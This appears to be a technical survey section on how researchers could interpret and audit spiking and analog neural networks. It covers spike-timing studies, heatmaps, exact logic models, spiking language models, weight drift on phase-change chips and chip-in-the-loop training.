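In *Beyond Rate Coding*, Yu, Sun and Goodman (2025) tested whether trained spiking networks use spike timing. They took an existing dataset of spoken digits encoded as spikes and removed spikes until each input neuron fired equally often in every recording. A conventional network given only the spike counts then scored 5%, which is chance level for 20 classes. A spiking network with two layers of 128 neurons scored 23%, and 48% when training could also adjust how long each neuron's spikes took to arrive. Removing spikes probably destroyed some timing information too, so these scores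 may understate how much the original recordings contained.

The team also shifted the spikes in time. When each spike was moved separately, typically by 25 milliseconds, the network still performed more than ten points better than one that used spike counts alone. Moving all of a neuron's spikes together by a similar amount removed that advantage, even though the intervals between its spikes stayed the same. The network therefore seems to have relied mainly on the timing of neurons relative to one another, which a tool that examines one neuron at a time would miss.

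Yu and colleagues found that a network could still classify the unmodified recordings surprisingly well from spike counts alone. A rate-based tool would therefore probably find part of what a spiking network does, but its results wouldn't show that it had missed the rest.

### Hidden voltages and approximate gradients

A spiking neuron's voltage affects what it does next, but its spikes don't reveal that voltage. Suppose two neurons are silent, so a spike log shows no difference between them, but one has a voltage of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Each loses 10% of its voltage per time step and fires if it reaches 1. If both then receive an input of 0.2, the first reaches 1.01 and fires, while the second reaches only 0.29.

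Activation patching is more complicated in a spiking network because the researcher has to patch voltages and spikes together and choose a time step as well as a neuron. If the researcher inserts a spike without resetting the neuron's voltage, the network enters a state it could never reach by itself, and its response may be misleading.

Like spiking networks, ordinary recurrent networks carry hidden values from one step to the next, and researchers have studied them for decades. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites work from the 1990s that sorted a recurrent network's hidden values into a few distinct states and described its decisions as moves between those states. The same approach might work for spiking networks.

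Many heatmaps use gradients to estimate how much each part of an input affected the answer. For spiking networks, researchers usually have to use the surrogate gradients from training. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), these gradients belong to a smoothed system rather than the network that actually runs.

For example, suppose a neuron reaches a voltage of 0.9, with one input contributing 0.05. The neuron stays silent with or without that input, but the surrogate slope from the earlier example is 1/(1 + 10 × 0.1)² = 0.25. A heatmap would therefore give the input some credit for an answer it did not affect. The map can still be useful because it includes neurons that were close to firing, but researchers need to check it by changing the input. Exact gradients may be possible for some networks, and *Design and Analysis of Temporal Representations in Neural Networks* (2026)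 cites several papers on computing them.

### Heatmaps for image classifiers

Researchers have developed several kinds of heatmap for spiking networks. *SVEBI* (De Laet, Behzadi-Khormouji et al., ECML PKDD 2025) compares how they work.

A spike activation map shows where a layer is active at each time step. It scores neurons by their recent spikes, without using gradients. The scores don't depend on the network's answer, so the map may highlight a part of the image that had nothing to do with the chosen category. Temporal spike attribution also uses the network's weights and the final voltages of its output neurons, which ties its scores to the answer. It was not designed for the convolutional networks common in image recognition, which apply the same small filters across a whole picture.

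De Laet and colleagues developed a method that finds the filters most closely associated with each category. They tested it on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits and on a spiking version of VGG19, a standard image classifier with about 140 million weights. The larger network processed each picture for 25 time steps and identified 50 kinds of animal with 90% accuracy.

1. The software records each filter's spikes for every training image and averages them over the time steps.
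2. A statistical method selects a small set of filters whose averages best predict the network's answer.
3. For each selected filter, the software finds the 100 images that activate it most, crops them to the part the filter responds to, and averages the crops into one picture.

Some of these pictures were easy to understand, such as those showing a zebra's stripes or the outline of an ox's head with horns. Others showed the surroundings in which an animal usually appears, as with polar bears and dolphins. Seeing this is useful to an auditor, because a network that recognizes dolphins by the water may fail to recognize one in a tank.

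To check that the filters mattered, the team switched them off. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of randomly chosen filters, in both networks and at every setting they tried. This is good causal evidence that the filters contribute to the answers, though it doesn't show how they work together.

The team then tested its heatmaps against two that use surrogate gradients. In the insertion test, the software starts with a blurred picture and restores the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest. A good map should make accuracy rise quickly. In the deletion test, the software blacks out the highest-ranked pixels first, and accuracy should fall quickly. The scores for the animal pictures summarize accuracy over the whole process:

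| Heatmap | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| De Laet and colleagues' filters | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Surrogate gradients | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Surrogate gradients, combined over a series of images from black to the original | 0.36 | 0.13 |

De Laet and colleagues suggest that their smooth maps do well on the insertion test because they restore whole patches of the picture, while maps of scattered dots do well on the deletion test because they damage many parts of it at once. The scores may therefore partly measure a map's texture. They did not include spike activation maps or temporal spike attribution in this comparison.

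These results also provide little evidence about timing codes. Averaging over time would give neurons A and B in the earlier example the same value of 0.2, and De Laet and colleagues acknowledge that averaging could lose timing information. The animal classifier started from the weights of an ordinary VGG19, so it may have inherited features that suit ordinary tools.

### Ordinary copies and exact explanations

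Another approach is to copy a spiking network's weights into a conventional network and explain the copy. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods for Spiking Neural Networks*, a master's thesis from Auckland, Jung (2026) did this using conventional networks with continuous activations, then applied SHAP, a popular tool that estimates how much each input contributed to an answer. In a test on network traffic, the copy reached up to 87% accuracy, and its explanations resembled those of a conventionally trained network. In another test, on data about individuals' depression, the most important inputs were mainly anxiety and diet, which agreed with earlier findings.

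An explanation is more plausible if it agrees with earlier findings, but the spiking network could still have used something else. An explanation of a copy of the network applies to the original only to the extent that both respond the same way to the same changes. A copy without spikes could also entirely miss information encoded in the timing of spikes.

*Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) translates spiking networks exactly into logic. The networks recognize handwritten digits and have 8 to 128 hidden neurons. The neurons do not leak, and every weight is 0 or 1 in some versions and −1, 0 or 1 in others. For each neuron and time step, the translation has a statement that is true if the neuron fires at that step, and a rule for when it fires.

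The team used this model to find a set of pixels that guarantees the network's output at a chosen moment. The software starts with all 784 pixels and removes one at a time. After each removal, a logic solver checks whether the remaining pixels still guarantee the output, and if they don't, the software puts the pixel back. Every pixel in the final set is therefore necessary to the guarantee.

With the faster of two solvers, a search took three to eight minutes on average for networks that distinguished three digits, and 16 minutes to an hour for networks that distinguished all ten. The explanations for the ten-digit networks averaged 280 to 437 pixels, up to 56% of the image. An auditor could trust such an explanation, but would learn little from a list of 437 pixels, which also doesn't describe what the hidden neurons represent. The method would be very hard to extend to large networks,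 because each check can become much slower as the network grows.

The exact model was more useful for testing another tool, SHAP. On average, 47% of the pixels that SHAP marked as relevant had no connection to the hidden layer, so they could not have affected the answer. The share fell from 57% to 37% as SHAP used more samples. Jung's explanations also depend on SHAP, though the data and networks were different. For spiking networks small enough to translate, researchers can find such mistakes with certainty.

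### Groups of neurons that fire together

*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) comes closest to a study of circuits in a spiking network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes circuit research as modelling how a network's parts affect one another to produce a behavior. Heatmaps and pixel lists do not show these interactions.

The main network in *Rare Events, Real Signals* has 11.2 million weights and sorts small pictures into 100 categories with 72% accuracy. The researchers recorded its spikes on 10,000 pictures, with four time steps for each. They looked for pairs of neurons in neighboring layers that fired together more often than chance would explain. To estimate what chance would produce, they repeated the calculation on 150 time-shifted versions of the recordings. Depending on the layers, about 7% to 14% of the pairs met this standard.

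For each neuron, this identified a group of partners in the previous layer. The neuron usually stayed silent until roughly 5% to 16% of its group fired at once, and then its chance of firing rose steeply. Knowing which partners had fired added little to knowing how many had. One number per neuron could thus summarize thousands of spike trains, the kind of summary that Kashif and colleagues doubted an auditor could get. The network also identified the picture's category most reliably during these rare bursts of joint activity.

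The results call for caution because the researchers concentrated on neurons whose behavior fitted this simple curve well, and others may be harder to summarize. Some members of a group also had no direct connection to the neuron they predicted. When the team shuffled the trained weights within each layer as a control, the characteristic response disappeared, which is evidence that training produced the pattern. However, the researchers did not silence a group to see whether the answer changed, and they describe such interventions as future work.

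Scale is another difficulty. Two layers of 8,192 neurons each have about 67 million possible pairs, which a computer can handle, but two layers of a million neurons each would have a trillion. An auditor of a very large network would have to sample pairs or follow only the connections that exist.

### Spiking language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a sparse autoencoder on a spiking network's activity. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies one to a model of brain recordings, but that model is a conventional transformer rather than a spiking network.

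Developers of spiking language models have mostly described spiking activity without testing what it does. *BiSpikCLM* (2026) maps which layers and words produce the most spikes. Activity was concentrated in a few layers when the model used two time steps and spread through more of the network when it used four.

In *NeuronSpark*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) went further, training a model with 1.16 billion weights from scratch on 2.1 billion tokens. It averaged 40.0% on eight tests, compared with 42.0% for Pythia-1B, a conventional model of similar size trained on 300 billion tokens.

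NeuronSpark runs 12 internal steps for each token and learns how much weight to give each step. On 64 prompts from children's stories, the beginnings of content words relied on later steps (average position 5.8) than words such as "the" did (3.8). Deeper layers also kept information longer. The usual measure of how slowly a voltage leaks away averaged about 3.5 steps in the early layers and 7.8 in the late ones.

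These patterns suggest that the model gives more processing to words that carry more meaning, but they don't prove it. A researcher could test the idea by forcing the trained model to use the same timing for every word and recording which answers changed. Tang and colleagues removed parts of the design before the main training run, and the altered versions failed to train properly, so those experiments cannot show what the parts do in the finished model.

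### Why a digital spiking network may be easy to read

Large spiking networks could still be readable despite the lack of large studies. An ordinary computer can exactly reproduce the calculations of a digital chip such as Loihi 2. Tang and colleagues, for example, report that the digital circuit designs they simulated for NeuronSpark passed bit-exact checks. Researchers with the weights, the starting state and the input could rerun such a model repeatedly, and record or change anything in it. The microsecond timing that worries Kashif and colleagues would not matter, because only the step number affects the result.

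Spikes also take little space to store. In *Rare Events, Real Signals*, a complete record of the spikes from 8,192 neurons over all 10,000 pictures takes 41 megabytes, at one bit per neuron per step. A conventional network with as many units and one 16-bit activation per unit for each picture would take four times as much. The average neuron fired 0.07 times per picture, so more than nine-tenths of the neurons were silent on a typical picture and a researcher could ignore most of them. Voltages would take more space, but a simulation can recalculate them when needed.

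Recording every neuron's spikes would be harder on the largest machines. At one bit per neuron, Hala Point's 1.15 billion neurons would produce 144 megabytes per step, or 144 gigabytes a second at a thousand steps a second. But its entire memory contents would fit in the memory of one H100. Researchers could run a copy there, more slowly if necessary, and record only the parts they were studying. Interpretability researchers rarely save every activation of a conventional language model either.

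Language models also keep many familiar parts when developers add spikes. For example, researchers can convert SpikingBrain's spikes back into ordinary activations. Even NeuronSpark, which did not start from a conventional model, passes continuous values from layer to layer, with 1,024 at each internal step. A researcher could train a probe or a sparse autoencoder on these values much as on any other model's activations.

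The spiking models closest to practical use are therefore probably the easiest to inspect. The networks that depend most on precise timing are harder to inspect, but those in Yu and colleagues' experiments have only a few hundred neurons. A capable language model that relied on precise timing would require new tools, and nobody yet knows how well those would work.

### Networks that keep learning

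Learning on the chip is a separate problem because it changes the weights, so an earlier explanation of them may no longer apply. Kashif and colleagues add that tiny differences in weights can change the behavior of a whole network. A single neuron can be this sensitive. In the example at the start of this section, B's receiver would stay silent with a weight of 0.652 and fire with a weight of 0.654. Whether such changes spread depends on the network. Yu and colleagues found that accuracy usually fell gradually as they disturbed the spikes, though they did not alter the weights.

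Saving the weights at regular intervals solves part of the problem. Copying the 17 megabytes in a Loihi 2 chip's neuron cores every minute would take about 24 gigabytes a day. The copy should also include the neurons' voltages and any running values that the learning rule uses. The software can save all of these at the end of a time step, when they are consistent with one another. An auditor can then load the copy into a simulator, where only the auditor can change it.

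Comparing two copies could also show what a system has learned. In Hajizada and colleagues' object-recognition experiment, each new example had its own neuron, so an auditor could easily find that neuron. The comparison would be harder for a network that stores what it learns from each example across many weights. Probes trained on one copy might fail on another and need retraining.

Saved copies don't show what happened between them. To reconstruct that, the owner would also have to save every input and the seeds of any random numbers, which could mean storing all the video from a robot's cameras. A device could also pass an audit and learn something dangerous the next day. The owner could prevent this by testing each new set of weights in a simulator before the device used it, but the device would then adapt more slowly, and fast adaptation is a main reason for learning on the chip.

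Auditing is harder when many devices learn separately. A million robots would have a million different models. If one in 10,000 had learned to do something dangerous, an auditor who checked a random sample of 1,000 robots would miss all the dangerous ones about 90% of the time, even if the auditor could read the sampled robots' weights perfectly.

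## Reading a network that lives in analog hardware

Researchers can copy a digital spiking network exactly and study the copy on another computer, but they may not be able to do this with an analog network. If a network learned on an analog chip where one device conducts 10% better than its neighbors, training would adjust the other weights to compensate, and those weights would be slightly wrong on any other chip. In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called this "mortal computation". *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes his explanation that such a computation "dies with the hardware".

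Hinton came to think that digital systems would probably win out over analog ones. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he explains that an analog device can pass on what it has learned only if another device learns to imitate its outputs, which is slow. But thousands of identical digital copies can each train on different data and then average their weight changes. He also thinks backpropagation scales much better than any learning method yet found for analog hardware.

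If mortal networks became common, an inspector would have to work on the device itself. There would be no spare copy, so a test that damaged the device would destroy the model. But no one could steal the model over the internet, and an authority that locked up the device would hold the only copy. If Hinton's later view is right, the most capable models will remain the ones that researchers can copy exactly, so one inspection will apply to every copy.

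Most analog systems fall between these extremes. What an inspector can do depends largely on how the developer trained the network:

| | Trained digitally, then written to the chip | Trained with the chip in a loop with a computer | Learned in the device itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the weights | Exactly from the original file, approximately from the chip | Often exactly, but the circuits' quirks matter too | Only by measuring the device |
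| Record activations | Usually, where the chip converts them to digits | Yes, where the system measures them for training | Only where someone can attach a sensor |
| Change one activation | Between layers | Between layers, or by replacing a neuron's spikes | By forcing a voltage or current at an accessible point |
| Repeat a run | Exactly on a digital copy, approximately on the chip | Approximately | Approximately, and only if learning stops |

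### Networks written to a chip after training

When a developer trains a network digitally, the original file records the intended weights exactly, but errors in writing them to the analog chip make the chip's weights slightly different.

Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022), in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*, measured the difference on an IBM chip. Each core holds a grid of 256 by 256 weights. They could have found the weights individually by putting a voltage on one input at a time, but they used a method that measures many at once:

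1. They programmed random weights into each core and sent it 2,048 random inputs.
2. They recorded every output.
3. They calculated the weights that best explained the outputs.

Each output depends on 256 weights, so 2,048 measurements give eight equations for each unknown weight, and much of the noise averages out. At the speed of the chip's high-precision mode, the multiplications would take about a millisecond, not counting data transfer.

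An inspector could use this method to measure what a chip holds. Recovering the developer's original weights is harder. When the chip used one device per weight, its results were about as precise as those of a digital chip with 3-bit weights, and most of the error came from programming. With two devices per weight, precision was between 3 and 4 bits.

The measurements also go out of date. The conductance of a phase-change device falls with time t according to:

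G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^−ν

Here ν is the device's drift exponent, and t₀ is the time of the first reading, which *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (2023) sets at 20 seconds after programming. Two devices that start at the same conductance, with exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, will be at 66% and 61% of that conductance after a day. Multiplying all outputs by one correction factor would leave the two conductances 8% apart, so an inspector would need to measure the weights again.

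Some devices never reach their targets. The programming method in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019) succeeded for 99.1% of the devices that were supposed to conduct. Measuring the chip would reveal the failures, which do not appear in the original file.

Newer devices are more stable. In *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026) added a thin conducting layer that carries much of the current when the phase-change material is in its glassy, unstable state. They could program conductances to within 2% of their targets, and a small array calculated with more than 5 bits of effective precision. One version had a median drift exponent of 0.006, which means a device would lose about 5% of its conductance in a day and 8% in a year. The array had only 80 devices, so it is not clear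 whether a factory could achieve this across billions of devices.

### How closely a chip matches its digital original

On a standard image-recognition test, Le Gallo and colleagues' chip got 92.81% of answers right, compared with 93.67% in software. Depending on how many errors they shared, the chip and the software could have disagreed on less than 1% of the images or on as many as 13.5%. When the chip wrote captions for photographs, its average scores were almost identical to the software's, yet some of the captions differed. An auditor who wants to rely on a digital copy should therefore compare individual answers as well as averages.

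Chips of the same design also differ from one another. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (2025) reports tests of five copies of an analog chip that computes with capacitors. Their average classification results differed from the software original by 0.84% to 2.18%, while repeated runs on the same chip had a standard deviation of less than 0.14%. Most of each chip's deviation therefore stayed the same from run to run. An inspector could measure that deviation and make a separate digital copy for each chip.

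The remaining variation comes from noise that changes with every multiplication. Researchers can reduce its effect by averaging many runs, but this cannot remove a programming error, which is the same in every run.

Some analog chips handle activations in digital form, which makes them easier to reach. IBM's chip digitizes the result of each multiplication, applies the activation function digitally and sends 8-bit numbers to the next core. In Le Gallo and colleagues' experiments, activations also left the chip between layers and passed through an ordinary digital circuit on the test board, where a researcher could have recorded or changed them. Le Gallo and colleagues plan to keep this traffic on the chip in later designs, which would then need a special output for inspectors. Leroux and colleagues' attention circuit would be harder to inspect because it keeps one of its intermediate signals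 analog.

### What a 3% weight error does to a feature

IBM's chip stops adjusting a weight once it is within 5 units of the target, on a scale that reaches 160 with two devices. That margin is about 3% of the largest weight. Suppose the chip computes a sum of 512 terms in which every input is 1, a typical weight is 1 or −1, and the largest weight is 4. If the typical error is 3% of the largest weight, a weight is typically off by about 0.12.

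Independent errors partly cancel, so the error in the sum grows with the square root of the number of terms:

0.12 × √512 ≈ 2.7

This error matters more when the sum is small. If the weights' signs are random, the sum is typically about √512, or 22.6, and the error is 12% of it. If nearly all the weights had the same sign, the sum would be about 512 and the error 0.5% of it.

Suppose a researcher has found a feature in the digital copy that changes an output by 2 when it is present. If only one output carries the feature, the hardware error of 2.7 could easily hide it. But features are often spread over many units. If 512 outputs each change by 2, some up and some down in a known pattern, a probe can use the pattern to align the signs and then take the average. The feature still moves the average by 2, while the hardware error shrinks to 2.7/√512, or about 0.12. Unrelated information in the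 input would typically move the average by about 1, even on a perfect digital chip, so the analog errors would hardly affect the probe.

Errors can build up over many layers. If 24 layers each added an independent error of this size, and later layers neither amplified nor reduced it, the error in the average would reach about 0.6. This would make a weak feature harder to detect, but the one in the example would still be detectable. An error that many outputs share, such as one caused by a change in temperature, would not average out.

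A 3% error therefore matters most for findings about single units or small differences. In those cases, the researcher could load the chip's measured weights into the digital copy and check whether the feature is still there.

### Networks trained with the chip in the loop

BrainScaleS-2, a research chip from Heidelberg University, has 512 analog neurons. Each neuron's voltage is a real voltage on a capacitor, and it changes about 1,000 times as fast as in a nerve cell. The weights are 6-bit numbers. Cramer, Billaudelle and colleagues (2020), in *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing*, trained the chip together with an ordinary computer:

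1. The chip ran the network on an input and recorded its voltages and spikes.
2. The computer inserted these recordings into an approximate software model and calculated surrogate gradients.
3. The computer wrote the adjusted weights to the chip.

Training this way requires many of the measurements an inspector would want. The chip sampled the voltages of 256 neurons every 1.7 microseconds, producing 1.2 gigabits of data a second. It usually recognized a handwritten digit within 8 microseconds, so each decision yielded about five voltage readings per neuron, along with the neuron's spikes. At the same rate, a chip with a million neurons would produce 4,700 gigabits a second, so its designers would probably have to let researchers choose which neurons to record.

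The weights can be read exactly, but they do not fully describe the network. Cramer and colleagues deliberately gave the neurons different thresholds and time constants, with a spread of up to 30%, while their software model assumed that all neurons were alike. Training hardly suffered, because the weights adapted to the differences. Copying only the weights to another chip would lose this match between weights and circuits, so the network is mortal in this limited sense. *Spiking Matters* (Göltz, 2026) also describes a method for training the delays between neurons, and a complete copy of a network trained this way would have to include the delays too.

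The best network on BrainScaleS-2 recognized 97.6% of handwritten digits, compared with 98.0% for a network trained purely in software. On spoken digits, the chip scored 80.6% and the software 79.9%. The chip and software networks had the same design but were trained separately, so an auditor can't infer from their similar scores whether a simulation of the chip's network would give the same answers as the chip.

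Researchers can also intervene on the chip. Cramer and colleagues silenced 15% of the hidden neurons after training, which increased errors by 37%. In a network that was trained with random neurons switched off, errors rose by only 10%. Such training makes a network more reliable but harder to interpret, because silencing a neuron may have little effect even if the network normally uses it.

Activation patching needs finer control. The chip can send external spikes to the same connections as its own, so a researcher should be able to silence one neuron and substitute different spikes. Software makes other experiments easier. *hxtorch.snn* (Spilger, Mauch and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that can run the same network on the chip or in simulation. *Scalable Network Emulation on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) describes networks that run partly on the chip and partly in simulation.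 A researcher could change the spikes that pass between the two parts.

### When an accurate digital model is not accurate enough

In *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm*, Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2021) applied a similar kind of training to physical systems that do not resemble neural networks. In one experiment, they sent laser pulses through a crystal that changed the light's color. Over five passes, the pulses carried the input and about 250 adjustable settings, and the final spectrum showed which of seven vowels the system had recognized. The crystal processed each input, while a digital model of it estimated how to change the settings.

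With the real crystal in the loop, the system reached 93% accuracy. When the team instead trained it entirely in the digital model and then transferred the settings to the crystal, accuracy reached only about 40%. They considered the model "remarkably accurate", but small errors built up from one pass to the next.

This result probably exaggerates how badly a digital copy would describe a finished system. Training inside a model can produce settings that work only because of the model's errors, a problem that settings trained on the real crystal would not have. A fair test of the copy would load the settings that succeeded on the crystal into it and compare its answers with the crystal's.

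A developer can nevertheless train a physical network without an exact copy of it. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (2024), a review of the field, explains that this method needs only an approximate digital model, though one is still hard to build for large systems. In the laser experiment, the team measured the light after every pass and rescaled the result digitally before the next one. A researcher could record or change the signal between passes, but would see only the combined effect of what happened inside the crystal.

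### Continuous dynamics and learning in the device

Some analog networks have no separate layers where a researcher could stop the calculation. Their voltages or oscillations influence one another continuously until someone measures the result. Un-0 and the Z1T models still have digital originals because their developers trained them on conventional hardware, but a physical version might behave differently from its original.

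Carvalho, Ulmann and colleagues (2025), in *An analog-electronic implementation of a harmonic oscillator recurrent neural network*, tested this with a network of four oscillators. They trained it in simulation to recognize handwritten digits, then built it on an analog computer and recorded each oscillator's voltage. In most cases, the voltages followed the simulation well. But when the team used the simulation's readout to turn the recorded voltages into answers, only 28.39% of them matched the simulation's answers. The readout depended on differences too small for the analog computer to reproduce.

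A new readout trained on the analog recordings restored accuracy to the level of the simulation. The recordings still contained the information, but in a slightly different form. A probe trained on a digital copy could fail for the same reason, so researchers should train and test probes on recordings from the device whenever they can.

Other designs might have no digital original. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) proposes building large AI models into fixed hardware whose physical processes need not correspond exactly to the operations of a digital network. It favors using machine learning to design the hardware directly. An inspector might measure the shape and materials of such a device without finding anything that corresponds to an individual weight.

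If a device does its own learning, an inspector could train a digital network to imitate its outputs, which is the method Hinton describes for passing on analog knowledge. The imitation might help predict the device's answers, but it could arrive at them differently. For example, in *Microscopic imprints of learned solutions in adaptive resistor networks*, Guzman, Martins and colleagues (2024) trained four simulated networks to do the same task from different starting points, and the networks ended up with quite different conductances.

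### Finding the important parts of a resistor network

Guzman and colleagues' work is also the research on learning hardware that most resembles the study of circuits in ordinary neural networks. Their simulated networks have 300 nodes, joined by resistors that adjust according to a local learning rule. In one task, two output voltages had to be particular combinations of two input voltages. For example, the second output had to equal 0.2 times the first input plus 0.1 times the second input.

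Their method scores each resistor by its "susceptibility":

1. Send one unit of current into a node and measure the voltage across every resistor.
2. Repeat this for each node.
3. For each resistor, square all the measured voltages and add them up.

The resistors with high scores were generally the ones whose conductance mattered most to the task. An inspector could calculate the scores without knowing the task. Two to ten voltage patterns accounted for nearly all of each score, so the description was also fairly simple.

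The important resistors conducted less well than their neighbors and acted as barriers. Some formed "walls" that kept regions at different voltages, and others formed "corridors" that directed the current. In the two-output task, a wall separated the second output from the second input. This fits the task, because the two inputs were about equally far from that output, but the second was supposed to influence it only half as much as the first.

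Guzman and colleagues argue that artificial neural networks don't allow this kind of physical insight, but researchers can still calculate how sensitive a digital network is to each weight. The advantage of a physical network is that researchers can estimate its sensitivity from simple electrical measurements. They have tested the method only in simulations of small, linear networks. A nonlinear network can settle into several states, each with its own pattern of important resistors.

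When a device keeps learning, the location of its changes may help inspectors interpret it. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) cites a resistor network that reduced forgetting by storing different tasks in separate regions. An inspector could compare such a network before and after it learned a task to see where that task was stored.

### Do findings carry over to analog hardware?

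In *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks*, Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the results of model inversion still hold when a spiking network moves to resistive memory. Model inversion is a privacy attack that adjusts an input until the network strongly associates it with a chosen answer. In a face-recognition network, for example, this can produce an image resembling a person in the training data. Interpretability researchers use similar methods to find out what a network responds to.

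The team's method averages over many random versions of the hardware noise. Adding noise to the weights made the reconstructions worse. Changing the neurons' firing thresholds reduced the network's accuracy but made the reconstructions up to 51.8% more similar to real images. Disturbing the spikes could reduce accuracy by a similar amount without consistently improving the reconstructions.

A chip's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how much an inspector or attacker can learn from it. This result comes from simulated hardware and still needs testing on a real chip.

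### The microprocessor test

Neuroscientists have always studied a physical network that they cannot copy, and some of their methods could apply to analog chips. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested several of these methods on the MOS 6502, a processor used in early Apple and Atari machines. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so the pair could check their results. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it started up the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

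They first removed one transistor at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were the most interesting because each affected only some of the games. Such a transistor performed a simple step, such as part of an addition, that the other games happened not to need, though a researcher might mistake it for a "Donkey Kong transistor".

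Other methods were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors' activity closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A method that infers causes from whether activity in one area predicts later activity in another found some real connections and missed others. The pair also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these matched the processor's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches were correct but explained little about how the processor worked.

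Jonas and Kording had complete, noise-free recordings and the ability to change anything, which is more than an inspector of an analog chip could expect. They needed experiments that isolated one function at a time and methods for describing how small parts combine into larger ones, which better access would not have given them.

The comparison is limited because a processor is not a neural network and the pair recorded only the start of three games. Interpretability researchers also have more targeted methods, such as activation patching.

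Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems that people already understand. Researchers could do this with analog hardware by taking a digital network whose features they know, writing it to a chip and giving a second team only the chip. If the second team could not find the known features, its methods would not be ready for a network that was trained on the chip and had no digital original.
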